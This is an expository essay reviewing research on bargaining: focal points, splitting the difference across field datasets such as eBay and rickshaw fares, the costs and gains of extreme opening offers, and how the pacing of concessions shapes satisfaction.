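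The economist Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a *focal point*, one that stands out so clearly that each person expects the other to choose it. The American Economic Association illustrates the idea with his question about how to meet someone in New York City without arranging it beforehand. People said they would wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon.

Schelling (1980) also tried the idea with money in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. He asked 40 people how much of $100 they would claim if they couldn't talk to their partner. If the two claims totaled $100 or less, each person would get what they had claimed. Otherwise, neither would get anything. Thirty-six people claimed $50.

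The focal point is sometimes a proportional split rather than an equal one. In another of Schelling's puzzles, people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a $25 tax bill without talking, and 12 of 16 chose to pay in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When he added figures on family size and spending habits, most people chose to pay half each.

A first proposal can become a focal point too. In one puzzle, two people had to pick the same letter from a list of five to win anything, and one of them proposed R just before the organiser banned further talk. With no way to agree on another letter, eight of the nine people who received this proposal chose R, although it paid them only $2 and another letter would have paid $5.

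Schelling argued that focal points also matter when people can talk. Someone who has been demanding 60% can come down to 50% and stay there, but if she comes down to 49%, the other side will expect her to keep going. At 50%, she has an answer to the question "If not here, where?" He didn't think the middle was necessarily fair, and gave the example of splitting the difference over a kidnapper's ransom. He also suggested that part of a negotiator's skill may be setting things up beforehand so that the obvious outcome is favourable. A piano seller can do this with her opening price, because a higher price raises the midpoint between it and the buyer's offer.

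### How often people split the difference

Schelling's samples were small and informal, and his players couldn't argue with each other. Much better evidence comes from Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, who collected complete sequences of offers from seven real settings. To compare rupees with dollars and tariffs, they calculated a *concession weight* for each new offer:

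γ = (*p*₃ − *p*₁) / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)

Here *p*₁ is a negotiator's previous offer, *p*₂ is the other side's reply and *p*₃ is the negotiator's new offer. A weight of 0 means she hasn't moved, and a weight of 1 means she has matched the other side's price. Suppose the piano seller opens at $950, the buyer answers $650 and she comes down to $860. Her concession weight is (860 − 950) / (650 − 950) = 0.3. If she had come down to $800, the weight would have been 0.5, which makes $800 a *split-the-difference offer*.

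In all seven settings, concession weights clustered at 0.5, which is an exact split of the difference. The table shows how often people offered such splits, and how much more often the other side accepted them than similarly generous offers in the same round.

| Setting | Negotiations | Exact splits, share of offers | Acceptance rate, all offers | Extra acceptance for an exact split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
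| Used cars, sold between businesses in the US | 21,734 | 18% | 38% | 12.0 points |
| Insurance claims for injuries in the US | 74,356 | 4% | 34% | 21.9 points |
| Street bargaining on a Spanish game show | 204 | 14% | 26% | 15.1 points |
| Auto rickshaw fares in Jaipur, India | 2,058 | 19% | 20% | 5.7 points (not significant) |
| Homes in Colorado | 176 | 8% | 73% | 15.8 points (not significant) |
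| Tariffs between countries, 1950–51 | 44,048 | 17% | 7% | 6.8 points |
| eBay | 6,976,776 | 12% | 20% | 8.5 points |

The clustering is unlikely to be peculiar to one market. The negotiations involved car dealers and insurers, who bargain for a living, and sums from less than a dollar for a rickshaw ride to hundreds of thousands for a house. The result for homes is not statistically significant, but a sample of only 176 negotiations made significance very unlikely.

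People were generally more likely to accept more generous offers. But Backus and Tadelis report that on eBay, offers slightly more generous than an exact split were less likely to succeed than the split itself. Improving on the midpoint by a few dollars may therefore reduce the chance of a deal. *Splitting the Difference in Incomplete-Information Bargaining* (Keniston, Larsen and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the seven-setting study, adds that exact splits were less likely to make the other side walk away.

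These figures don't prove that splitting causes acceptance. People who propose an exact split may also be easier to deal with in other ways. Part of the rickshaw data is closer to an experiment, because some passengers were surveyors who followed a script and did not choose their own offers. When the surveyor made the first offer, exact splits raised acceptance by 16.5 points, a result on the edge of statistical significance. When the driver made the first offer, the rise was only 3.3 points, which could easily be chance.

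People also split the difference in laboratory experiments. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie* (Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, 2023), pairs bargained by computer over up to three items and could make offers in any order. Most pairs took turns anyway, and exact splits were the most common way of narrowing the gap. The odds of acceptance were about four times as high for an exact split as for other offers that demanded the same share of the surplus.

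### Why halfway looks fair

In many experiments, people divide a known sum equally because they think it fair. A piano buyer and seller don't know the surplus, so they can't deliberately divide it equally. Keniston and colleagues suggest why the midpoint between their two offers might still look fair to them.

Suppose the seller asks $1,400 for the piano and the buyer refuses. Any sensible buyer who valued it at less than $1,400 would have refused, while one who valued it at more might have accepted or might have held out for a better price. So $1,400 is the highest value the seller can safely assume from the refusal alone. If the buyer then offers $600 and she refuses, $600 is likewise the lowest reservation price he can safely assume she has. The two refusals leave a possible surplus of $800, which a price of $1,000 divides equally.

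The actual surplus is $400, and a price of $1,000 gives all of it to the seller. The reasoning goes wrong because it uses only each side's refusal and ignores why the other side chose that particular number. Keniston and colleagues think this is a realistic limit on what people work out during a negotiation, and it probably is, since inferring a reservation price from an offer takes a theory of how the other person bargains. But it also lets either side enlarge the apparent surplus by naming a more extreme price.

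Other patterns in the data fit this account. Among used-car offers, 18% fell exactly halfway between the two most recent offers, but only 5% fell halfway between an earlier pair. On eBay, the figures were 12% and 4%. Car sellers also gave the auction house a secret reserve price before bargaining began. They were much less likely to split the difference between that price and the buyer's offer, so people seem to average the numbers that both sides can see.

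Two simpler explanations are that halfway is easy to calculate and that an exact split might signal a final offer. Keniston and colleagues reply that people often keep bargaining after the other side refuses a split, and that ease of calculation doesn't explain why recipients accept splits more often. The second reply is only partly convincing, since a recipient may also want an obvious place to stop, as Schelling suggested.

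The laboratory results give his account some support. In one version of the experiment, Bochet and colleagues told both players the total surplus, so neither player had to infer it from refusals. Exact splits still had almost four times the odds of acceptance. A buyer who thinks the midpoint is fair may change his mind when he realises that the seller inflated her opening price, but one who just wants an obvious place to stop may accept it anyway.

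### How much the opening price adds

If the seller opens at $1,400 and the buyer offers $600, the midpoint is $1,000, the most he would pay. If he offers $200 instead, the midpoint is $800, and they share the surplus equally. The $200 offer is exactly as exaggerated as her opening, though it looks rude. It is $400 below the least she would accept, and her opening was $400 above the most he would pay.

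More generally, suppose she opens *x* dollars above his reservation price and he answers *y* dollars below hers. The midpoint is then

800 + (*x* − *y*) / 2

When negotiators split the difference, equal exaggerations cancel out. If one person exaggerates more, that person gains half of the difference between the two exaggerations. Neither offer has to be extreme for this to happen. In an example from Bochet and colleagues, a buyer values goods at 30 and the seller's cost is 10. The buyer offers 12, the seller asks for 20 and they settle at 16. Both offers are inside the bargaining zone, but the buyer gains 14 and the seller only 6.

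If the counteroffer stays the same, each extra dollar in the opening price adds 50 cents to the midpoint. But an opening price usually changes the counteroffer as well. If the buyer's counteroffer rises by *k* dollars for each extra dollar in the opening price, the midpoint rises by

(1 + *k*) / 2

If each extra dollar in the opening offer raises the counteroffer by 20 cents (*k* = 0.2), splitting the difference raises the final price by 60 cents, with 50 cents coming from the higher opening offer and 10 from the higher counteroffer.

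Some buyers have a much higher *k* than that. In the rickshaw, tariff and eBay data, Keniston and colleagues found that first counteroffers clustered at half the opening demand. They explain this as buyers splitting the difference between the asking price and zero, the lowest reservation price a seller could have. A buyer who always answers with half the asking price has a *k* of 0.5, so every extra dollar the seller asks for adds 75 cents to the midpoint. If she asks $1,200 for the piano, he answers $600 and they settle at $900. If she asks $1,400, he answers $700, and the $1,050 midpoint is more than he can accept.

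To fully cancel the effect of a higher opening price, a buyer needs a *k* of −1, which means lowering his counteroffer by a dollar for each dollar the seller adds. A buyer who wants to pay $800 should answer $1,400 with $200, and $1,500 with $100. At $1,600 he would have to offer nothing, and above that no counteroffer can bring the midpoint down to $800. The seller has no such limit because he can always ask for more. Against a high enough opening, the buyer's only defence is to refuse to treat the midpoint as a fair price.

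### Who proposes the split, and when

After the seller opens at $1,400 and the buyer counters with $600, she proposes splitting the difference at $1,000. The buyer can accept, or he can apply the same rule to the two latest offers, $600 and $1,000, and propose $800. If she agrees, they share the surplus equally. He is using her own idea of fairness to seek a lower price, and his only risk is that she loses patience.

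Suppose they carry on like this, each always proposing the midpoint of the last two offers. The offers run $1,400, $600, $1,000, $800, $900, $850 and so on. Each step is half as long as the one before and goes in the opposite direction. If *d* stands for the first step, *p*₂ − *p*₁, the offers approach

*p*₁ + *d* − *d*/2 + *d*/4 − … = *p*₁ + (2/3)*d* = (1/3)*p*₁ + (2/3)*p*₂

The limit is therefore one third of the first offer plus two thirds of the second, or about $867 here. Each extra dollar in the opening price now adds only 33 cents if the counteroffer stays the same, or (1 + 2*k*)/3 dollars if the counteroffer rises by *k* dollars.

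| Opening price | Counteroffer | Price after one split | Seller's share of the surplus | Limit of repeated splitting | Seller's share of the surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $950 | $650 | $800 | 50% | $750 | 37.5% |
| $1,400 | $600 | $1,000 | 100% | $867 | 67% |
| $1,400 | $200 | $800 | 50% | $600 | 0% |

The first offer counts for less because the person who made it also makes the first split, when the gap is widest. The seller comes down by $400, the buyer goes up by $200, and the seller then comes down by another $100. If they keep splitting the gap until it closes, the seller concedes twice as much as the buyer.

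She could do better by repeating her price of $1,400 and waiting for him to suggest meeting in the middle. He would then have moved from $600 to $1,000 while she stayed at $1,400, and she could propose splitting the remaining difference at $1,200. An offer to split the difference is a concession, and the other side may treat it as the starting point for the next concession.

Keniston and colleagues found a similar pattern in a theoretical model where both sides split the difference every time. If they reach a deal, the side that accepts the last offer can expect to gain more than the side that made it, up to about two and a half times as much if both are very patient. The model has many other solutions, including 60/40 splits of the gap, so it shows that repeatedly splitting the difference can be rational but doesn't predict it.

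Negotiators sometimes split the difference repeatedly. If the other side had just proposed an exact split, a negotiator was more likely to propose one too, by 14 percentage points in the insurance data and 13 in the eBay data. In used-car sales and rickshaw rides, the previous split made no detectable difference.

An extreme opening offer helps most when the other side agrees to split the difference early, before the person who made the offer has had to make concessions. If the piano buyer stays at $600 until the seller has come down to $1,100, the midpoint is $850, and the buyer pays $150 less than he would have by splitting at once.

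### Where the exploit breaks down

Splitting the difference exactly was the most common compromise in many of these negotiations, but it made up at most 19% of offers in any of the seven settings. On average, negotiators conceded less than half of the gap between their last offer and the other side's in every round of every setting except homes, where buyers' second offers went 71% of the way to the list price. In most rounds elsewhere, the average concession was between 20% and 45% of the gap. Used-car sellers conceded especially little, averaging 18% and 14% in their first two replies, compared with almost 40% for the buyers.

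A smaller concession from the recipient makes an extreme opening less profitable. If the piano buyer answers $1,400 with $600 and then moves only 30% of the way towards the seller, he offers $840, and each extra dollar in her opening adds 30 cents to that offer. But small concessions don't protect him if hers are equally small. If both always move 30% of the way, their offers approach $929, above the $867 they would reach by repeatedly splitting the difference. The buyer does better only if he concedes more slowly than she does.

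Some people refuse to change their price. Send and Serena (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of Stubborn Bargaining*, found that eBay sellers who had repeated the same demand in the past were more likely to do it again. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* found that others on eBay move gradually and match the size of each other's concessions.

The most important limit is that people split the difference less often when the first two offers are far apart. Keniston and colleagues divided the lower offer by the higher one and compared this ratio with how often the third offer was exactly halfway between them. In all six settings where they could do this, splits were rarer when the ratio was very low. For the game show, rickshaws and homes, splits were most common when the lower offer was about 60% to 90% of the higher one. For cars, insurance claims and eBay, splits kept becoming more common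 as the offers got closer.

If a seller opens at $950 and the buyer counters at $650, the counteroffer is 68% of the opening price, inside the range where splits were most common. If the seller opens at $1,400, a $600 counteroffer is 43% of the opening price and a $200 counteroffer is 14%. The $200 counteroffer best protects the buyer from a bad midpoint, but it also makes a split less likely.

Keniston and colleagues suggest two reasons for the pattern. The midpoint of two distant offers is more likely to fall outside the bargaining zone, and people may feel that an unreasonable offer doesn't deserve a compromise. The data can't separate these reasons. Nor can they show how many splits a given seller would lose by asking for more, because the offers weren't randomly assigned. But the pattern fits an older rule of thumb from the game theorist Howard Raiffa. According to ADR Times' *The Predictability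 of Distributive Bargaining*, he showed that a settlement is likely to fall midway between the first two *reasonable* offers.

In insurance claims, injured people often began by demanding far more than they eventually received. Insurers seldom responded by offering half, though buyers on eBay often did. Half of such a demand could easily have been more than the insurer expected to lose in court.

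A piano seller who is thinking of opening at $1,400 faces the same problem. If a buyer answers $600 and they split the difference, she gains $400, compared with $200 if she opens at $950 and he answers $650. If buyers who won't split the difference leave, the higher opening earns her more only if more than half of the buyers who would have split at the lower one still do.

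## When an extreme opening offer costs the person who makes it

An extreme opening offer can raise the price of a completed deal and still lose money on average, because some people walk away from it. Whether it pays depends on both effects:

expected gain = (chance of a deal) × (gain if there is a deal)

The piano seller can always get $600 from the dealer, so a price of $850 gains her $250.

The table compares two opening offers. It assumes that the buyer answers with $600 and that the buyer and seller split the difference if they reach a deal. The chances of a deal are invented.

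| Opening price | Final price | Seller's gain | Chance of a deal | Expected gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1,100 | $850 | $250 | 80% | $200 |
| $1,400 | $1,000 | $400 | 45% | $180 |

Opening at $1,400 earns the seller $150 more when she makes a sale, but $20 less on average, because a deal is less likely. She would need a 50% chance of a deal to earn as much on average as she would with the lower opening offer.

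The better opening also depends on her alternative. If the dealer had offered $800 and nothing else changed, she would expect to gain $40 by opening at $1,100 and $90 by opening at $1,400. If he had offered only $300, the figures would be $440 and $315. Extreme openings therefore suit people who lose little when a negotiation fails.

### Low offers on eBay

A real seller doesn't know her chances of a deal at each opening price. The largest body of evidence on these chances comes from eBay's Best Offer system, where a seller lists an item at a price and a buyer can propose a lower one, which the seller can accept, refuse or counter. Schweinsberg and colleagues analysed 26 million of these negotiations to find out how low a buyer should start. They call the buyer's opening a first offer, although it is a reply to the seller's listed price.

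Lower offers from buyers were associated with lower final prices, and the relationship was roughly linear. *Optimizing Counteroffers* (Teichmann, Petrowsky and colleagues, 2025) used the same data and estimated the slope at about 0.8. For an item listed at $100, a buyer who offered $60 instead of $70 would pay about $8 less, if the seller agreed to sell.

According to ESMT Berlin (2023), where one of the researchers works, the risk of impasse fell as offers dropped from 100% to 90% of the list price, rose steadily as they dropped from 90% to 20%, and then levelled off. The levelling off makes sense, since a seller who won't take $20 for a $100 item probably won't take $10 either. The risk also dipped at simple fractions of the list price, so an offer of $50 for that item was less likely to end in impasse than an offer of $51.

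Oddly, an offer of 98% of the list price fails more often than one of 90%. Teichmann and colleagues suggest that sellers may take offence at an offer just below the list price. They also found that the pattern disappeared for offers made soon after the seller listed the item, when any discount raised the risk of failure. A seller with a new listing may still hope that someone will pay the full price.

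Schweinsberg and colleagues weighed the chance of a lower price against the risk of impasse and estimated that a buyer's best opening offer was, on average, 80% of the list price. The best offer ranged from 33% to 95%, depending on the product, the demand for it and how much the buyer minded losing it. A collector who has looked for a particular camera for years should offer far more than someone who would be happy with any of a dozen similar ones.

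They also found that final prices were closer to the buyer's offer than to the list price, which they call a "buyer bias". This may be because some sellers accept an offer at once, which makes the final price equal to the buyer's offer. *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information* reports a field experiment in which researchers made 3,586 offers on eBay and sellers accepted 43% of them outright. Even if everyone who kept haggling met exactly halfway, immediate acceptances would pull the average final price towards the buyers' offers. They would also make the slope of 0.8 steeper than anchoring alone could explain.

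### What the eBay data leave open

Nobody assigned these offers at random, so the data can't show how much of the pattern the offers caused. Suppose a seller lists a camera at $500 when others sell the same model for $300. Buyers will offer perhaps $250, and the camera will either sell far below its list price or not sell. Across many such listings, low offers would go with low sale prices and frequent impasses, even though the inflated list price caused all three. Teichmann and colleagues got similar price results after controlling for the number of bidders and listing photos, but neither control measures how overpriced an item was.

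Buyers also differ, and one who opens low may not want the item much and may give up at the first refusal. The field experiment avoids this problem because the researchers made all the offers, and sellers still accepted higher offers more often.

An impasse on eBay is also hard to interpret. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla (2022), in *Negotiation Impasses*, put the failure rate at 55%. Some of those negotiations had no bargaining zone, so no offer could have led to a deal. But Freyberger and Larsen, in *How Well Does Bargaining Work in Consumer Markets?*, estimate that for the median product, 37% of negotiations fail even when the buyer values the item more than the seller does. The low offer may have caused some of these failures, and the seller's stubbornness may have caused others. A buyer who fails may also get the same camera from another seller that evening, in which case he loses almost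 nothing.

### A low reply to a list price

Teichmann and colleagues avoided this problem by randomizing the offers in an experiment, although the sale was hypothetical. They asked 213 people to imagine selling a bike online for $160. Each person randomly received an offer of either $120 or $80, either ten minutes or two and a half weeks after the listing went up.

Sellers who received the $120 offer expected a final price of about $136 and put the risk of impasse at 34%. Those who received the $80 offer expected about $116 and put the risk at 59%. Without the 19 sellers who accepted immediately, the expected prices were $138 and $118, each within $2 of the midpoint between the offer and the list price. This fits the suspicion that immediate acceptances produce much of the buyer bias on eBay.

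The table applies the formula for expected gain to these numbers for two buyers, one who would pay up to $160 for the bike and one who would pay up to $200.

| Buyer's reservation price | Expected gain from offering $120 | Expected gain from offering $80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $160 | $16 | $18 |
| $200 | $42 | $34 |

The low offer is better only for a buyer whose reservation price is below about $167. A buyer who values the bike more has more to lose from an impasse and should offer more. The exact threshold means little because the sellers were only guessing at prices and risks, but the calculation helps explain why Schweinsberg and colleagues' best offers vary so much between buyers.

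The delay helped the buyer. Sellers who had waited two and a half weeks expected to settle for about $7 less than those who had waited ten minutes, and they put the risk of impasse at 41% rather than 52%. On eBay, later offers were also associated with fewer impasses and slightly lower prices, by one or two percent of the list price for every hundred days. The bike sellers did not think the late buyer was any less eager, so they had probably become less hopeful about finding another buyer. If so, a low offer is less likely to backfire once the other side worries about ending up without a deal.

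### Offence and walking away

People sometimes leave a negotiation because they are insulted, even when they could still gain from a deal. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment from the 2012 paper *Starting high and ending with nothing*, in which renters and landlords bargained in a simulated housing market. Renters who received an extreme first offer were more likely to walk away than those who received a moderate one, and offence explained the difference. Similarly, Petrowsky and colleagues later found that anger was the best predictor of expected impasse.

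Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla call an impasse *forced* when only one side wants to stop negotiating. When they asked people about their most recent failed negotiation, 39% described a forced impasse, 44% said neither side had wanted to stop, and 17% said both had. An offended renter who walks away forces an impasse on a landlord who may have been willing to lower the rent.

The 2012 experiments also varied the recipient's power. Powerful and powerless negotiators were equally offended by extreme offers, but it was the powerless ones who walked away. One would expect the reverse, because a person with poor alternatives loses more by leaving. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla cite other research in which negotiators with weak alternatives reached an impasse less often.

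Perhaps a powerful recipient expects to push the offer back to something reasonable, while a powerless one sees no point in trying. Leaving may also have been easier because the housing market was simulated and nobody risked losing a home. The experiments are good evidence that weak negotiators resent extreme offers as much as strong ones do, but weaker evidence that a family with nowhere else to live would act on that resentment.

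An aggressive offer can also make the negotiation less satisfying for the person who makes it. Lipp, Smolinski and Kesting (2023) found in *Beyond the First Offer* that more aggressive counteroffers lowered subjective value for both negotiators.

Some people never reply to an extreme opening offer. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from an impasse, because no negotiation has begun. The eBay figures have a serious omission here, since they cover only negotiations that started with a buyer's offer. If a seller lists a $300 camera at $900 and nobody responds, the figures leave it out. In auctions, sellers can gain by starting low instead. According to *Start low or start high*, low starting prices attract more bidders, and the resulting activity makes people think the item is worth more, so the final price can end up higher. This works only if many people might want the item, so a seller with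 one potential buyer gains nothing from starting low.

Some evidence supports Max Bazerman's suggestion that people in experiments are more eager to agree than real negotiators. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla searched the text of more than 175 negotiation exercises and found 3,055 words that suggested agreement, such as "deal", and 232 that suggested impasse. In one common exercise, the two sides share $18 million if they agree and lose time and money if they don't. The exercises also tend to have very wide bargaining zones, 72% to 100% in one case, compared with about 5% for car purchases. An ambitious offer that falls inside the zone in a classroom exercise could therefore easily fall outside it when someone is buying a car.

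### Lost goodwill and lost time

A negotiator who opens with an extreme offer can lose later business, even when the other side accepts. Maaravi, Pazy and Ganzach (2014), in *Winning a battle but losing the war*, tested this with the pharmaceutical plant exercise and 176 business students in Israel. They told a third of the buyers to open with an extreme offer and ignore any number the seller named. They told another third only to do their best, and gave the rest no advice.

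Buyers who followed the anchoring advice paid an average of 19.9 million shekels, about 1.6 million less than the other buyers. But their sellers were less willing to deal with them again (3.56 out of 5, compared with about 4.2 in the other groups).

Sellers seemed to react to their poor results rather than to the tactic itself. In the analysis, they got a worse price, judged that they had done badly compared with their classmates, felt less satisfied and so became less willing to return. The instructions had no further effect once the analysis accounted for these steps. If this is right, a seller who never realises that the price was poor will not resent the buyer.

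In the other experiment, 52 MBA students traded computer chips in a room for 20 minutes. Each had 12 different chips to buy or sell and could deal with a given partner only once. Maaravi and colleagues gave half of them the same anchoring advice. The advice led to more impasses:

| Negotiators using the tactic | Negotiations ending in impasse |
| --- | --- |
| Neither | 3.9% |
| One | 6.7% |
| Both | 15.4% |

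Negotiations also took longer, averaging 47 seconds when both people used the tactic and 34 when neither did. Students with the advice closed an average of 9.7 deals, compared with 11.3 for students without it.

Total profits averaged 470 with the tactic and 521 without it. Dividing profits by deals gives about 48 per deal with the tactic and 46 without it, so the tactic brought roughly 4% more profit per deal but 14% fewer deals. Most of the gain per deal went to buyers, who captured 54% of the surplus with the tactic and 48% without it. Sellers captured about 44% in both cases, perhaps because they usually name a price first anyway.

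The paper's title warrants some caution because the difference in total profits was not statistically significant, even on a one-tailed test, which is the more lenient kind (*p* = 0.065). The evidence for fewer deals and more impasses is much stronger. The advice also combined three things, so the extra impasses may have come from ignoring the other side's numbers rather than from the extreme openings.

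Lost time matters most to someone with many possible negotiating partners. A salesperson who spends an extra hour recovering from an absurd opening offer could have spent it with another customer. The piano seller has only one piano to sell, so she loses only an afternoon if the negotiation is slow.

A resentful counterpart can also do harm after signing. Schweinsberg, Thau and Pillutla mention sabotage and lawsuits among the possible results of a poor agreement. But they also point out that a negotiator may want an impasse, to show others in the market how tough she is and get larger concessions from them. Repeated dealing therefore doesn't always favour moderation. A company that bargains with thousands of suppliers might accept losing a few to build a reputation for toughness.

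### One-off sales to desperate or uninformed buyers

The drawbacks described so far depend on the counterpart being able to leave, recognising a bad offer or having a later chance to respond. When none of these conditions holds, an extreme opening offer is much more attractive.

Suppose the man who wants the piano needs it for a concert tomorrow and the shop across town has closed. He would now pay up to $2,000, so an opening of $1,400 is within his reservation price. It may anger him, but he has nowhere else to go. If his chance of agreeing is 95% at an opening of $1,100 and 85% at $1,400 (again, invented figures), and the final prices stay at $850 and $1,000, the seller's expected gains are about $238 and $340. The higher opening lost her money with the first buyer, but with this one it raises her expected gain by over $100.

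The final price might not stay at $1,000 either, because desperate buyers tend to make higher offers. In *Buyers, Maybe Moving Second Is Not That Bad After All* (2021), Maaravi and Heller asked people to name an opening offer for the pharmaceutical plant. Buyers who knew that their only alternative would cost 32 million shekels offered 21.8 million on average, while those who knew of the alternative but not its cost offered 18.0 million. The 32 million figure may itself have acted as an anchor, so the experiment can't separate the effect of desperation from that of seeing a large number. Either way, a buyer who starts higher will pay more if the two sides split the difference.

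We can learn little from the eBay results about a buyer who has no good alternative. Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts* quotes a researcher who thinks that buyers generally have more market power than sellers on eBay, because they can easily find a similar product while a seller sees few interested buyers. A seller there who asks for too much will often lose the sale, but someone buying the last generator in town during a power cut can't easily go elsewhere.

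An uninformed buyer may be able to leave but see no reason to. If he doesn't know what pianos cost, $1,400 may not seem extreme enough to offend him, and he may pay $1,000 and go home satisfied. In the plant exercise, sellers' reluctance to return depended on thinking they had done badly, but this buyer has no classmates' results to compare with his own.

The result on power from the 2012 experiments is the main reason to doubt that desperate people are always easy to exploit. Some will walk away from an insulting offer even when doing so hurts them, and a seller can't be sure in advance which ones. But buyers with a terrible alternative lose much more by walking away, so anger probably protects them less than being able to buy from another shop would.

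In a one-off sale, the seller also has no future business with the buyer to lose. An extreme offer could still hurt her reputation if he told other people about it. Maaravi and colleagues cite research by Tinsley and others in which experienced negotiators won larger profits, but not when they had a reputation for hard bargaining. A reputation would affect the seller's next sale only if the next buyer had heard of it, and few people who buy a used piano ask about the seller first.

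## Concessions and why people can be satisfied with worse deals

People who bargain rarely expect to pay the first price they hear. *Sequential Bargaining in the Field* reports that buyers' first offers on eBay averaged 61% of the list price, and bargained prices averaged 73%. Sellers seem to allow for this by setting higher list prices. In nearly every product category, listings that invited offers had higher average list prices than listings that didn't. But sellers may also invite offers more often on valuable or unusual items, which could explain some of the difference.

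A seller who expects to come down has a reason to start higher, and a higher start gives her more to concede. The table shows three possible sales of the piano, each ending at the midpoint of the two offers.

| Opening price | Counteroffer | Final price | Discount from opening price | Buyer's gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $950 | $650 | $800 | $150 | $200 |
| $1,100 | $600 | $850 | $250 | $150 |
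| $1,400 | $600 | $1,000 | $400 | $0 |

The buyer who gets the biggest discount, $400, gains nothing, because he pays no less than the $1,000 that the shop across town charges. He could work this out, but the discount may still please him.

### Offers accepted at once

People can also be unhappy with a deal because the other side gave in too easily. In a 2002 experiment by Galinsky and three colleagues, which Kray and Gelfand (2009) describe in *Relief versus Regret*, a shop owner asks a customer to make an offer for an Oriental rug. In one version of the story, the owner accepts immediately, and in the other, the two trade several offers before agreeing on the same price. Participants were much less satisfied when the owner accepted immediately. They thought more about how they could have done better, and these thoughts accounted for the difference in satisfaction.

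Unless the scenario fixes the price, people whose first offer is accepted immediately often do better because, as Oesch and Galinsky point out, they don't have to make any concessions. They may still learn the wrong lesson, since people who had this experience were less willing to make the first offer in their next negotiation. However, those who thought most about what they could have done differently spent longer preparing for that negotiation.

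The disappointment is partly reasonable. If the rug seller says yes without hesitating, he would probably have taken less. If he resists for ten minutes, the customer has some reason to think the price is near the seller's limit. But a seller can pretend to be reluctant, and then the customer is satisfied because of a false signal.

Kray and Gelfand found that some people prefer immediate acceptance to haggling. They asked 34 students to imagine negotiating a salary for a job that usually paid about $45,000. In one version, the student asks for $50,000 and the employer agrees immediately. In the other, the student asks for $54,000, the employer offers $46,000, and they agree on $50,000 after 20 minutes. Women reported more relief when the employer agreed immediately (5.33 on a seven-point scale) than after haggling (4.00). Men reported less relief when the employer agreed immediately (4.22)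 than after haggling (5.29), but that difference was not statistically significant.

The exact figures mean little with so few participants. In a larger experiment with 135 students, women cared more than men about the relationship with the employer, but only when it was unclear whether hard bargaining was appropriate. A third experiment found no difference in men's and women's reactions to immediate acceptance when the norms were clear. People who dread arguing can apparently be satisfied with a worse price if they avoid the argument.

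### The pace and presentation of concessions

Kwon and Weingart (2004) varied the timing of concessions in *Unilateral concessions from the other party*. In a written scenario and then a role-playing experiment, the other side conceded immediately, gradually or only after a delay, and attributed the concessions either to the negotiator's skill or to outside constraints. In the scenario, timing affected how satisfied people were with the other party and how much they thought the item was worth. One plausible reason is that when a seller drops her price at once, the buyer suspects something is wrong with the item.

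The size of each concession can also affect the price. An article from the American Association for Physician Leadership describes an experiment in which a landlord came down to $1,200, either in equal steps or in steps that got smaller. Participants' last offers averaged $879 after shrinking steps, about 8% more than the $811 average after equal ones. Shrinking steps make a negotiator seem close to their limit. A piano seller who goes from $1,100 to $950, then $880, then $850 appears unwilling to go much lower, even though she would accept $600.

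A negotiator can also make a concession more welcome by giving the other side credit for it. In *Acknowledging The Other Side In Negotiation* (2008), students who favoured legalising marijuana bargained face to face with someone secretly working for the researchers who pretended to oppose it. When this opponent acknowledged that the student had influenced a concession, without conceding anything more, the student thought the concession was larger, was more likely to accept it and liked the opponent more. The negotiation was about a political position and not a price, but a seller can give a buyer credit in a similar way by telling him that he drives a hard bargain.

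### Concessions in return

Negotiators tend to answer concessions with concessions, which Backus and Tadelis call "reciprocal gradualism". In eBay negotiations where the seller accepted the buyer's second offer, the average list price was about $120 and the buyer opened at about $75. The seller then came down by $13 and the buyer went up by $12. When the seller refused the buyer's second offer, the average list price was about $200, and the seller had come down by only $6 while the buyer had gone up by $14.

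The buyers in the failed negotiations conceded more dollars, but on more expensive items. Sellers conceded about 11% of the list price in the successful negotiations and about 3% in the failed ones, while buyers conceded about 10% and 7%.

Sellers rarely refuse to move at all. In *An Empirical Analysis of Insistent Bargaining*, a later version of their paper on stubborn sellers, Send and Serena (2022) found that only 1.3% of sellers' first counteroffers repeated the list price. Sellers did this most often when the buyer had offered either almost nothing or almost the full price. Reciprocity fits the reaction to very low offers, since the buyer has conceded little, but not the reaction to very high ones. Send and Serena suggest that in those cases the seller is trying to get more from a buyer who seems soft. They also cite Green and Plunkett, who used the eBay data to train software to bargain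 and found that the software sellers responded especially harshly to generous offers, which signal that a buyer will pay more.

Sellers who repeated their list price reached agreement less often, and when they did agree, their prices were not significantly different. None of this proves that one side's concession causes the other's, because two people who are both keen to trade will both concede a lot. But if negotiators do reciprocate concessions, someone who opens with an inflated offer can win a real concession by giving up money they could never have got. Suppose the piano seller comes down from $1,100 to $1,000, and the buyer responds by going up from $600 to $700. She has given up nothing, because he would never have paid more than $1,000, but he has given up $100 that he could have kept.

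Psychologists have tested the same exchange with favours. In the *door-in-the-face technique*, a person makes a large request, is refused, and then makes the smaller request they wanted all along. Robert Cialdini and colleagues introduced it in 1975. In one of their experiments, they asked 72 students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours. Some had first refused to volunteer at a detention centre for two hours a week for at least two years. The researchers argued that these students saw the smaller request as a concession and felt obliged to make one in return.

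Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with 410 people in Cologne and reported the results in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*. The table shows how many people in each study agreed to the zoo trip, according to passages from the paper on the annotation site Hypothesis (2021).

| Request before the zoo trip | Agreed in 1975 | Agreed in the replication |
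| --- | --- | --- |
| Large request, which they refused | 54.1% | 51.3% |
| Another small request | 33.3% | 29.6% |
| None | 33.3% | 37.9% |

Results from the group that heard another small request first show that being asked twice isn't enough to produce the effect. The advantage over asking once was smaller in Cologne, 13 percentage points instead of 21, but still statistically significant (*p* = 0.034). SPSP's *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time* reports that further analyses also supported reciprocity as the reason.

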